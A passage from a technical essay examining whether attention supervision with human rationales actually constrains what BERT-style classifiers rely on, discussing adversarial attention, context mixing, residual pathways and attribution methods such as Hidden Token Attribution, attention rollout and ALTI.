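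Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with equal attention weights and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". A model that can classify reviews almost as well with equal weights can probably also learn to do so with weights that follow the rationales, so attention supervision may change the weights with little effect on the classification loss.

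Fixing the attention weights reduced accuracy far more when Vashishth and colleagues gave the models two texts. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, training with equal weights reduced accuracy from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text only gates its vectors, whereas attention in these tasks also depends on a second text. The model's design suggests a simpler explanation. The second sentence influences the prediction only through the attention weights, so fixing them cuts the classifier off from that sentence and leaves it at about chance level for three labels. The weights therefore constrain what this model computes. BERT reads both sentences as one input, so no single row of attention weights is the only route for information from the second sentence.

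Attention weights can vary between training runs even without an intervention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial parameters. The attention weights were similar across models on SST but varied widely for discharge summaries without a diabetes diagnosis. On such data, a difference in attention weights after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the intervention caused the difference.

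In their most relevant experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a second model that imitates the predictions of an existing one while using different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b).

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original model, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the predictions, so the loss falls when the predictions are similar and the weights differ. The adversary uses the same parameters for all texts, so its attention weights cannot be fitted to each text independently.

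With λ = 0, a model trained on IMDb reviews ended up close to the original weights, with a divergence of 0.043. At λ = 0.0008 the divergence rose to 0.405, but F1 was 0.906 and the predictions differed by only 0.014 on average. At λ = 0.005 the divergence reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888. On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the divergence from 0.15 to 0.51 and hardly changed F1, although the researchers used the test set to choose when to stop training those models. F1 fell more on the diabetes data, from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, but conclude that searching for weights separately for each text had greatly exaggerated the effect.

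Training an adversary is much closer to attention supervision than swapping weights is, because it shows that training can change the weights drastically and keep almost the same predictions on new texts. But the adversary's weights only have to differ from the original ones, whereas supervision requires a high weight on particular words. Similar predictions also don't guarantee that the models rely on the same words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, address reliance more directly by training several kinds of model, including BERT, to put little attention on words they still use for their predictions.

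### Frozen weights in a network without context

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether alternative weights are as informative as the original ones. They froze the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network classify the text. The table gives the F1 scores for the original BiLSTM, for the adversary at λ = 0.001, and for the simpler network with each set of frozen weights.

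| Dataset | Original BiLSTM | Adversary | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets. They worked better than weights it learned for itself, which gave 0.888 on IMDb and 0.699 on the diabetes data. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something about word importance that is useful beyond the model that learned it. The adversary's weights were much less useful, and worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, but they worked as well as the original weights on the anemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute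 this exception to the large share of positive examples and to a few telling words that are hard to replace. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the original weights on that dataset.

Comparing the adversary with the simple network that used its weights is more informative about attention supervision. On IMDb, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.905 and the simple network only 0.700. The words at the positions the adversary attended to were evidently poor evidence on their own, so the adversary probably used information from other words, which its recurrent encoder had brought to those positions. If so, training had given high attention weights to words other than the ones the model used, which was possible because the representations were contextualized.

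The same test would be a poor check on supervised attention. Annotators mark words that are good evidence for the label, so weights that match their rationales should help a simple network even if the supervised model doesn't rely on those words.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The finding that equal weights do little harm applies to a layer that only combines the vectors of a recurrent encoder. In BERT, attention is also the only way for information to move between positions, so equal weights in every layer would be a much more drastic change. The [CLS] row in BERT's last layer works more like the recurrent models' attention layer, but BERT's layer has 12 heads and a residual connection. These make it plausible that BERT's predictions would change little even if that row changed a lot, although the recurrent experiments can't show how much it could change. Serrano and Smith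 caution that multi-head attention and lower layers may behave differently.

The effect of mixing information between positions is more likely to carry over, since BERT mixes it in every layer. DeYoung and colleagues tested a related architecture, with an LSTM and a single attention layer on top of BERT. They removed the highest-scoring tokens from each text, at several levels from 1 to 50 per cent of the tokens, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted label. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.129 for tokens chosen by attention, 0.142 for gradients and 0.058 for random scores. It was 0.187 for LIME, which estimates each token's importance from the model's predictions on altered copies of the text. In a fact-checking task, attention was barely better than random scores, at 0.037 against 0.034, while LIME reached 0.212.

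On the film reviews, attention nevertheless agreed with human rationales better than the other scores. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the words people marked rank above unmarked ones, was 0.417, compared with 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME. Attention over BERT's representations can therefore match human rationales better than these other scores, even without being trained to do so, and still not be the best guide to which words the prediction depends on.

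## How token representations take in information from other tokens

Attention over BERT's vectors can match human rationales and still be a poor guide to the prediction, partly because the vector at a word's position also holds information from other tokens. For example, an exclamation mark can affect the prediction through the vector at "great" even when the mark itself has almost no attention weight. This can happen in short texts as well as long ones, and it doesn't depend on finding different attention weights that give the same output.

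### A punctuation mark in the vector for "great"

A two-layer network with one head per layer is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose three entries of each token vector matter for the label. The first holds the word's sentiment, which is +1 for "great", −1 for "awful" and 0 for anything else. The second holds the punctuation, which is +1 for "!" and −1 for "?". The third, m, starts at 0 for every token. The heads read the kind of token at each position from other entries.

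In layer 1, the query at "great" matches the keys of punctuation marks, so nearly all of its attention weight goes to "!". The head copies the punctuation entry into m, and the layer adds the result to the existing vector. After rounding, the vector at "great" changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), or to (1, 0, −1) if the text ends in "?". The other positions give their weight to [CLS], whose value vector is zero, so the head adds nothing to their vectors.

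In layer 2, the [CLS] query matches the keys of sentiment words. Its score is 5 for "great" and 0 for the other two tokens, so "great" gets a weight of 0.987. The head passes on only m, and the classifier predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

| Text | [CLS] weight on the sentiment word | Sentiment of the word | m at its position | Result at [CLS] | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
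| "great film !" | 0.987 | +1 | +1 | +0.99 | positive |
| "great film ?" | 0.987 | +1 | −1 | −0.99 | negative |
| "awful film !" | 0.987 | −1 | +1 | +0.99 | positive |
| "awful film ?" | 0.987 | −1 | −1 | −0.99 | negative |

If the annotator marked the sentiment word, the KL divergence between the rationale and the attention weights is only 0.013 for each text. Yet the punctuation always determines the prediction, and replacing "great" with "awful" does not change it.

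This example supports the weakest version of the claim better than the earlier one, in which large values made up for small weights. The earlier example fitted a single text and needed values as large as 16.5, whereas this network uses the same parameters for all four texts and no value above 1. Without supervision, [CLS] could have attended directly to the punctuation and received the same +1 or −1. Deleting "great" does affect the two networks differently, because the supervised one then loses m along with the word. But if "film" and "!" also store m in layer 1, [CLS] receives the same number wherever it attends, and this difference disappears too.

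DeYoung and colleagues warn against reading attention weights as weights over words, and this network is an example of why. The weight of 0.987 applies to the vector at the position of "great", but the only information [CLS] takes from that vector came from "!".

Mixing can be useful. In "not a great film", a good classifier has to combine "not" with "great", and the position of "great" is a sensible place to do so. But the attention loss cannot distinguish useful context from a spurious cue. To give "great" a high weight, the [CLS] query has to match a key that identifies the word, so L_expl favours vectors that preserve the word's identity, but those vectors can also hold m.

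Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) were more hopeful in *Enjoy the Salience*. They noted that attention scores usually relate to tokens in context rather than to individual tokens, and they expected supervision to reduce mixing by shifting attention to other informative words. Their loss compared the last layer's average [CLS] attention with keyword scores from TextRank, an algorithm that ranks the words of a text without human annotation. They then counted the tokens they had to remove before the model's decision changed. This count is evidence about which tokens the model needs, but it doesn't show whether the vectors became less mixed.

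### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues developed a method called Hidden Token Attribution to measure how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT. Let x_i be the input vector of token i, and e_j the vector at position j after a given layer. The derivative ∂e_j/∂x_i describes how every entry of e_j responds to a small change in every entry of x_i, and its norm summarises all these responses in one number. The contribution of token i to position j is this number divided by the total for all tokens:

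c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖.

Gradient methods usually explain a decision by differentiating the model's final output. Hidden Token Attribution instead differentiates an intermediate vector, and the contributions it measures to a given position add up to one. Because the method needs no label, Brunner and colleagues could apply it to pre-trained BERT-base without fine-tuning. They used the 408 sentence pairs in the development set of MRPC, a paraphrase corpus.

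| After layer | Median contribution of a token to its own position | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By this measure, other tokens account for almost nine tenths of the sensitivity of the vector at a typical position in the last layer. The token at that position contributes the remaining 10.7 per cent. The examples average 58 tokens, so this is about six times an equal share of 1.7 per cent. The token at a position is also still the largest single contributor in 70 per cent of cases.

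From layer 4 onwards, the representations of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs mostly kept more of the original token's contribution than those of determiners, prepositions and conjunctions. Annotators often mark adjectives such as "great" as reasons for a sentiment label, so the words in a rationale may be less mixed with other tokens than the median suggests. But annotators of film reviews tend to mark whole phrases, which also contain function words.

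At every depth, tokens took in the most information from their closest neighbours, although distant tokens became more important in later layers. In one sentence, for example, "long" in "long-term" took in information mainly from "term" and from the same words in the paraphrase. "Fit" took in information first from its neighbours and then, in later layers, from its object, "strategy". [CLS] was an exception and collected information mainly from around the separator between the two sentences. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's pre-training, in which the model uses [CLS] to predict whether one sentence follows another.

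Locality makes a single cue far from the rationale less likely to end up in the vectors of the marked words, but it does much less to keep out a cue that occurs throughout a text. Herrewijnen and colleagues replaced every full stop with "!" in the positive reviews they altered, so nearly every marked word had an exclamation mark nearby.

### Why a vector can keep its identity and still carry context

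Brunner and colleagues also found that BERT's vectors remain recognisable as their original tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vector at each position back to that position's input vector, then checked which input vector in the same text was closest to the map's output. At the last layer, the closest vector belonged to the correct token 93 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for random guessing.

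This is a strong result, but the test is easier than it sounds because the map only has to pick out one token among about 58, not among the 30,000 in BERT's vocabulary. The input vectors also encode position, which could help identify the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains much of the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

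How the vectors encode token identity also changes with depth. Without a trained map, the vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4, and then the share of correct matches fell steadily. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 per cent of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

A token can often be identified from its representation even when other tokens contribute heavily to it. In the last layer, another token contributes more than the original one at about 30 per cent of positions, but the linear map fails to recover the original token at only about 7 per cent. So at roughly a quarter of all positions, the map must recover the original token even though another token contributes more.

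The small network shows how this is possible. After layer 1, the vector at "great" is (1, 0, 1). One linear map can recover the sentiment of "great" from the first entry, and another can recover the punctuation from the last. In a real vector, the added information need not have its own entry, but if the layer adds m times some direction u to the original vector, a linear map can still remove u and leave nearly everything else intact. BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so losing one will rarely make a token indistinguishable from the others in its text.

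Brunner and colleagues had much less success when they trained maps to recover the token one, two or three positions away, and the success rate fell further with distance and depth. This is better evidence against the mixing route than the 93 per cent figure, since it suggests that vectors don't contain complete copies of their neighbours. But the example only requires a vector to distinguish "!" from "?", which it can do without holding enough information to reconstruct the neighbouring token.

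A recent theorem supports the same point for decoders, the transformers used in most text generators, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last position if the model starts from random parameters and trains for a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. The proof requires every component to be smooth, which limits such collisions to an exceptional set of parameters. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models.

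In principle, the last vector of a decoder identifies both its own token and the entire preceding text. But the theorem guarantees only that different texts produce different vectors. The difference could be very small, and later layers might not use it. The theorem also doesn't cover bidirectional encoders such as BERT.

### What gradient norms miss

Hidden Token Attribution measures sensitivity, which is only a rough substitute for content, partly because the denominator adds up many small responses. Suppose that in a text of 58 tokens, the derivative for each of the 57 other tokens has a norm 4 per cent as large as that for the token itself. The token's own contribution is then 1 / (1 + 57 × 0.04), or about 30 per cent, close to BERT's median after layer 1. So a low percentage can come from many individually weak influences. Text length matters for the same reason. On CoLA, a grammar dataset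 whose examples average 11 tokens, Brunner and colleagues found slightly larger own contributions and attributed them to the shorter texts.

The norm also gives every entry of a vector equal weight, whether or not the classifier uses it. Suppose the vectors in the small network have 768 entries, and layer 1 copies all 768 entries of "great" and adds one number from "!". If the attention weights stay fixed and the norm is the square root of the summed squares, the derivative has a norm of √768, or 27.7, for "great" and about 1 for "!". The exclamation mark contributes about 3.5 per cent to the position of "great", but it alone determines the prediction. In another network, a token could contribute 90 per cent of a vector through entries that no later layer uses.

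Gradients can also fail to show an influence because they measure only the effect of small changes. If a feed-forward network set m to exactly +1 or −1 whatever the size of the punctuation entry, a slight change to that entry would have no effect, so the derivative would be zero. But replacing "!" with "?" would still reverse the prediction.

Other measures of mixing avoid some of these difficulties. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the length of what attention brings in from other positions with the length of what remains of a position's own vector, partly through the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two, and in BERT-type models it was considerably below 0.5 for each attention block. Hidden Token Attribution assigns about 69 per cent to other tokens after the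 first layer alone. The two figures are compatible because the ratio uses the combined length of the added vectors, while Hidden Token Attribution adds up separate sensitivities. A statement such as "70 per cent of the vector comes from context" therefore depends heavily on the measure.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) measures each contribution by its distance from the vector that all contributions produce together. This distance depends on the contribution's direction as well as its length, which matters because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out. The method then traces the contributions back through the layers to the input tokens.

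Value Zeroing, the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change, without using gradients. Zeroing only the value leaves the attention weights unchanged. Deleting or altering the token's input vector would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, making it hard to tell what the token itself had contributed. In layer 1 of the small network, zeroing the value of "!" would change the vector at "great" from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0), removing exactly the information that the classifier uses.

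All of these methods measure how strongly tokens affect a representation. They don't measure whether the prediction depends on that effect, because only the later layers and the classifier determine that.

### Mixing in newer encoders and decoders

Recent encoders restrict attention in some layers, but their token representations can still take in information from other tokens. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, which has 28 layers. In every third layer, each token can attend to the whole text, while in the others it can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side. The average SST snippet is short enough that this limit has no effect. In the average IMDb review, fewer layers connect distant tokens directly, but ten layers can still move information across the whole text.

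Word order also matters in decoders, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "great film !", the position of "great" cannot receive information from the exclamation mark, but it could receive information from a cue earlier in the review. The last position can attend to the whole text, so it could collect information from any of the words.

Some heads in decoders limit mixing between tokens by directing attention to a position that contributes little information. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines this in Gemma 7B, where changing one token affected the model's representations much more when the mixing rate was higher. In one head, the special token at the start of the text had the smallest value vector, so a high weight on it added little to other positions. A high attention weight therefore doesn't always mean that a lot of information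 is moving between tokens.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how well vectors preserve token identity in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. They trained a linear map for each layer and compared its output with every token in the vocabulary, a harder test than choosing among the tokens of one text. Identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became partly recoverable again in later layers, then less so near the end. In BERT, by contrast, identifiability fell gradually with depth. A poor result for a linear map doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the vectors may encode it in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

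Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, go further and conclude that vectors in deeper layers no longer correspond cleanly to individual tokens. They traced how the vectors became mixtures of several positions and found that their cosine similarity to the original embeddings had dropped substantially by the middle layers. But BERT's vectors also drift away from their inputs, and a linear map still recovers most of the tokens. The drop in similarity therefore shows that the vectors changed, but not that they stopped corresponding to their tokens. Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled token embeddings and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. A plausible attention map is therefore weak evidence that the underlying vectors represent the words shown on the map.

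### Punctuation as a store of context

In the example, "great" carries information from "!", but mixing may usually run the other way. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single position. A better reconstruction implies that the position holds more context. Across the OPT, Phi and Llama model families, determiners and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, while nouns were among the worst and adjectives were also difficult. This fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that content words in BERT keep more of their own contribution. However, reconstructing an entire passage requires far more information than the single distinction stored in m.

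Removing punctuation from the input also reduced accuracy slightly. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.0 to 41.9 per cent. Razzhigaev and colleagues interpret such losses as evidence that the models store context at the removed tokens' positions. Accuracy could also have fallen because the altered text is unusual.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that decoders use punctuation in this way because a full stop is the earliest position at which information about the whole sentence is available. The paper cites two earlier studies that found information about a sentence's truth or sentiment at punctuation marks. In a review, a model might therefore rely on the word "great" but get the word's sentiment from the full stop that follows.

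Such a model would have a high attention loss even though it relies on the right word, because supervision would penalise it for where it reads the evidence. Pruthi and colleagues found that classifiers can remain accurate even when the words that decide the label receive very little attention. The weight on "great", whether low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether the model uses the word.

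## What reaches the classifier without passing through the supervised weights

Evidence from unmarked words can reach the classifier through the vector at a marked word or through [CLS]'s own vector, which may already contain that evidence when it enters the supervised layer. Even within that layer, the supervised weights are only one of several factors that determine the output.

### The terms of the [CLS] update

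Let x be the vector at [CLS] as it enters the supervised layer, x_j the vector at position j, and α_j^h the weight that [CLS] gives to position j in head h. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum of terms α_j^h f^h(x_j), where f^h(x_j) is what position j would contribute if its weight were one. Leaving out constant terms, the whole update is

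u = norm(x + Σ_h Σ_j α_j^h f^h(x_j)),

new vector = norm(u + FFN(u)),

where norm is the normalisation step and FFN the feed-forward network.

| Term | What it carries | Does L_expl penalise it? |
|---|---|---|
| x | everything [CLS] collected in lower layers | no |
| α_j^h in supervised heads | how much of each position enters the sum | yes, though often only the average over heads |
| α_j^h in other heads | the same, for heads outside the loss | no |
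| f^h(x_j) | the content and size of each contribution | no |
| FFN and norm | further processing of the [CLS] vector | no |

The last layer's attention weights don't depend on that layer's value matrices, its feed-forward network or the classifier, so L_expl gives these no gradient and only L_cls trains them. L_expl trains only the last layer's query and key matrices and the lower layers.

Averaging over heads also leaves individual heads some freedom. If eleven of twelve heads give all their weight to "great" and the other gives all its weight to "!", the average weight on "great" is 0.917, and the KL divergence from a target of 1, 0, 0 is only 0.087. Heads have much more freedom with a softmax target on a long text. For an IMDb review of average length, two heads could attend only to marked words and ten only to unmarked ones, and the average could still match the target almost exactly.

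### A cue that [CLS] already holds

In a two-layer network with one head per layer, evidence can bypass the supervised weights through the residual connection. In layer 1, [CLS] attends to the punctuation mark and records it in entry m of its vector as +1 for "!" or −1 for "?". The other positions attend to [CLS], whose value vector is zero, so the vector at "great" still holds only "great". In layer 2, [CLS] attends to the sentiment word and adds its sentiment s, which is +1 for "great" and −1 for "awful". The residual connection preserves m, and the classifier computes 3m + s, which is 3m + 1 when the text contains "great".

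| Text | m, from layer 1 | s, from layer 2 | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great film !" | +1 | +1 | +4 | positive |
| "great film ?" | −1 | +1 | −2 | negative |
| "awful film !" | +1 | −1 | +2 | positive |
| "awful film ?" | −1 | −1 | −4 | negative |

If the annotator marked the sentiment word, the layer-2 weights match the rationale on all four texts, yet the punctuation always decides the label. Replacing "great" with "awful" changes the score by 2, while replacing "!" with "?" changes it by 6. The punctuation affects the score without any of its information entering the marked word's vector.

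Suppose another network attends to the sentiment word in layer 1 and the punctuation in layer 2. With the same classifier, it gives the same score as the first network on every text, including texts with words deleted. But its last-layer weights fall on the punctuation, so its attention loss is very high. The two networks rely on their input in the same way, but only the first has a low attention loss. This proves the weakest version of the claim, at least for networks without feed-forward and normalisation steps.

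The example doesn't show that training would turn one network into the other. But the eleven layers below the last in BERT-base contain 132 heads that could bring a cue to [CLS], and supervising the last layer doesn't penalise this. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that their models retained evidence from unmarked words in lower layers, where the attention loss did not apply.

The feed-forward network cannot bring in information from other positions, but it can transform the information already at [CLS]. It could enlarge m, or subtract s after the supervised head has added it. Subtracting s would leave a score of 3m, and the word with nearly all the attention weight would have no effect.

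### Small weights on long vectors

An attention weight multiplies a vector, so its effect also depends on the vector's length. If f("!") were 20 times as long as f("great"), a head could give "!" 5 per cent of its weight and "great" the other 95 per cent, and the weighted vector for "!" would still be slightly longer (0.05 × 20 = 1, compared with 0.95).

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in pre-trained BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a typical head, the standard deviation was 22 per cent of the mean, so most vectors were between about 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length. In the head with the greatest relative variation, the longest vector was about 13 times the shortest. A ratio of 20 is therefore far from typical. If "great" has a weight of 0.95 and "!" a weight of 0.05, a vector for "!" that is 1.56 times as long as the one for "great" (1.22 / 0.78)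 only reduces the advantage of "great" from 19:1 to about 12:1. Training would have to change the value vectors considerably for length alone to reverse the order.

A model may compensate for a small attention weight more easily through a vector's direction than through its length, because the classifier responds to only some directions in the [CLS] vector. Suppose that f("!") and f("great") both have length 10, but f("!") points entirely in the direction that raises the score for "positive", while f("great") has a component of only 0.2 in that direction. With a weight of 0.05, "!" adds 0.5 to the score, while "great", with a weight of 0.95, adds only 0.19. Measuring the length of each weighted vector would not reveal that "!" contributes more.

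The measurements show that BERT already uses small vectors to offset large weights. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for full stops and commas, but only −0.06 for other tokens. This fits the idea that heads attend to [SEP] when they have nothing useful to add. A rationale target of 1, 0, 0 leaves no weight for [SEP], so a supervised head with nothing useful to add would instead need small value vectors for the marked words, or a feed-forward network that removes its contribution.

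Rare words also tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average vector length was 0.75, but between rank and attention weight it was only 0.06. A rare name that happened to predict the label would therefore probably start with more influence through this route than a common punctuation mark.

### How much attention adds to a vector

The same researchers extended the analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation step in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, divides by the standard deviation and scales each entry by a learned factor. Once the standard deviation of the complete vector is known, normalisation can be applied to each part of the sum separately. The output of an attention block (attention, residual connection and first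 normalisation) is therefore an exact sum of one vector per position plus a constant.

The context-mixing ratio, computed from this sum, is the share of the length that comes from other positions. It depends greatly on which parts of the block the calculation includes.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base, Wikipedia | BERT-base, SST-2 | RoBERTa-base, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
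| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 18.5% | 16.2% |

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but a different pre-training procedure. A ratio of 18.8 per cent means that the vector from other positions is, on average, less than a quarter as long as the vector that the position keeps. The ratio was stable across training runs, averaging 17.5 per cent over 25 versions of BERT-base with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It was higher in small models, at 37.3 per cent in the two-layer BERT-tiny, and lower in BERT-large, at 14.9 per cent.

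The paper gives several reasons for the low ratios. Attention gives high weights to short vectors, and the learned factors in the normalisation step favour the residual part. The value and output matrices also shrink a typical vector to 0.88 times its length in BERT-base. This last explanation doesn't hold for every model. In RoBERTa-base, the same matrices lengthen a typical vector by a factor of 1.30, yet the mixing ratio is even lower than BERT-base's.

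Averaging probably contributes too, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The average of four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.5. If supervision concentrates a head's weight on one or two marked words, less cancels, so attention may add more to [CLS] than it does in an unsupervised model.

These figures make the residual route plausible, but they come from pre-trained models without fine-tuning and leave out the feed-forward networks. They are also averages over all positions, whereas attention supervision depends on [CLS]. In BERT-base, the mixing ratio of [CLS] was highest in the last or second-to-last layer, so supervision of the last layer acts where attention has a comparatively large effect on [CLS]. In RoBERTa-base, the ratio was highest in the first layer. Ferreira and colleagues supervised a classifier from the RoBERTa family, which may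 have made it easier for evidence to bypass the last layer's weights.

### A strong residual connection cuts both ways

A strong residual connection keeps the vector at the position of "great" closer to the word itself, so a weight on that position comes closer to being a weight on the word. At [CLS], it also preserves what the lower layers collected, so the supervised weights control a smaller part of the final vector. Low mixing ratios therefore strengthen the residual argument against attention supervision but weaken the argument from mixing.

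The residual route also depends on some mixing in the lower layers, because [CLS] starts with no information about the text and can get it only through attention. If attention had almost no effect in those layers, the vector at each marked word would mostly represent that word alone, but [CLS] would also reach the last layer with almost no information about the text. Information about the words could then reach the classifier only through the supervised weights, so supervising them would constrain what the model computes.

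Both routes remain possible despite the low mixing ratio in each layer, because mixing accumulates. If a position keeps 81.2 per cent of its vector in each layer, only about 10 per cent of the original remains after eleven layers. This is a rough calculation, since it treats vector lengths as shares and ignores information that leaves a position and later returns. Before BERT-base's last layer, information from a cue could have entered both [CLS] and the marked words at many points, although no single layer replaces much of their vectors.

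The balance can also differ between positions. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the mixing ratio was 19 to 30 per cent for [MASK], the token that hides a word during pre-training, compared with 15 to 20 per cent overall. BERT mixes more at [MASK] because its training task requires it to predict the hidden word from context. Fine-tuning might similarly increase mixing at [CLS] while leaving the representations of the marked words relatively unmixed. The residual route would then be strong even though the mixing route is weak.

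### Supervising every layer and head

One response is to supervise the [CLS] row in every head of every layer. If [CLS] never attends to "!", it cannot receive m directly, and the network that computes 3m + s no longer works. Supervising each head separately also prevents one head from attending to the punctuation while the others compensate in the average.

Even supervising every [CLS] row does not prevent mixing, because the representation of "great" can still include the cue from "!" and carry it to [CLS].

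To close this route as well, the loss would have to cover the rows of all positions, so that "great" could also attend only to marked words. If every unmarked word had a weight of exactly zero everywhere, no value vector could carry information from "!" to another position. But this target would restrict the use of context that makes a transformer useful. The score between two positions in layer 1 depends only on the two tokens and their positions, so the head would have to recognise marked words with almost no context. It could not learn that "great" is a reason in "a great film" but not in "the Great Wall" unless the annotators had also marked the words that distinguish the two.

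A softmax also never produces a weight of exactly zero, and later steps can enlarge a small signal. If [CLS] gives "great" 99 per cent of its weight in layer 1 and "!" the remaining 1 per cent, the entry m is +0.01 or −0.01. A classifier that computes 300m + s then produces scores of about +4 and −2 again, while the KL divergence in layer 1 is only 0.01. Feed-forward networks before the classifier could also enlarge m. Ten of them, each multiplying m by 1.6, would increase it more than a hundredfold. Training might not find such a solution, because a faint signal has to stand out from everything else in the vector.

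Comprehensive supervision would therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for the classifier to use a cue without attending to it. It would also impose the rationale on heads that track syntax or combine "not" with "great", which could make the classifier worse at its task. An intermediate option is to penalise a single score per word that summarises attention across all layers.

### Attention rollout

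Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout as a summary of this kind. They start from the observation that a layer with a residual connection turns its vectors V into V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. They average A over the heads and halve the sum so that each row adds up to one:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout scores. To score a word, rollout multiplies the weights along each path from that word to [CLS] and adds up the products.

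In the network that computes 3m + s, half of the final [CLS] vector comes from its previous state, and half of that state comes from "!". Rollout therefore gives "!" a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It also gives "great" 0.25 and [CLS] itself the remaining 0.5. This is a clear improvement over the last layer's attention weights, which are about 1 for "great" and 0 for "!".

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. But when they used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify sentiment and compared the scores with gradients, the correlations were only 0.09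 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout. They caution that approximating the flow of information with attention weights requires many simplifying assumptions.

Attention rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which implies a mixing ratio of about 48 per cent, but the measured ratio is below 20 per cent. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, the differences between heads, the feed-forward networks and the classifier. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still applies it to image classifiers with the same equal weighting (a factor of 0.5), and notes that rollout's scores don't depend on which label the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it only as a description of how attention propagates, not of how the vectors change.

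### ALTI and DecompX

ALTI is the distance-based method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. Let y_i be the output of the attention block at position i, and t_ij the part of it that comes from position j, including the residual connection when i and j are the same. The contribution of j is

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − t_ij‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − t_ik‖),

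where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part that is too far from the output gets a score of zero. ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention matrices.

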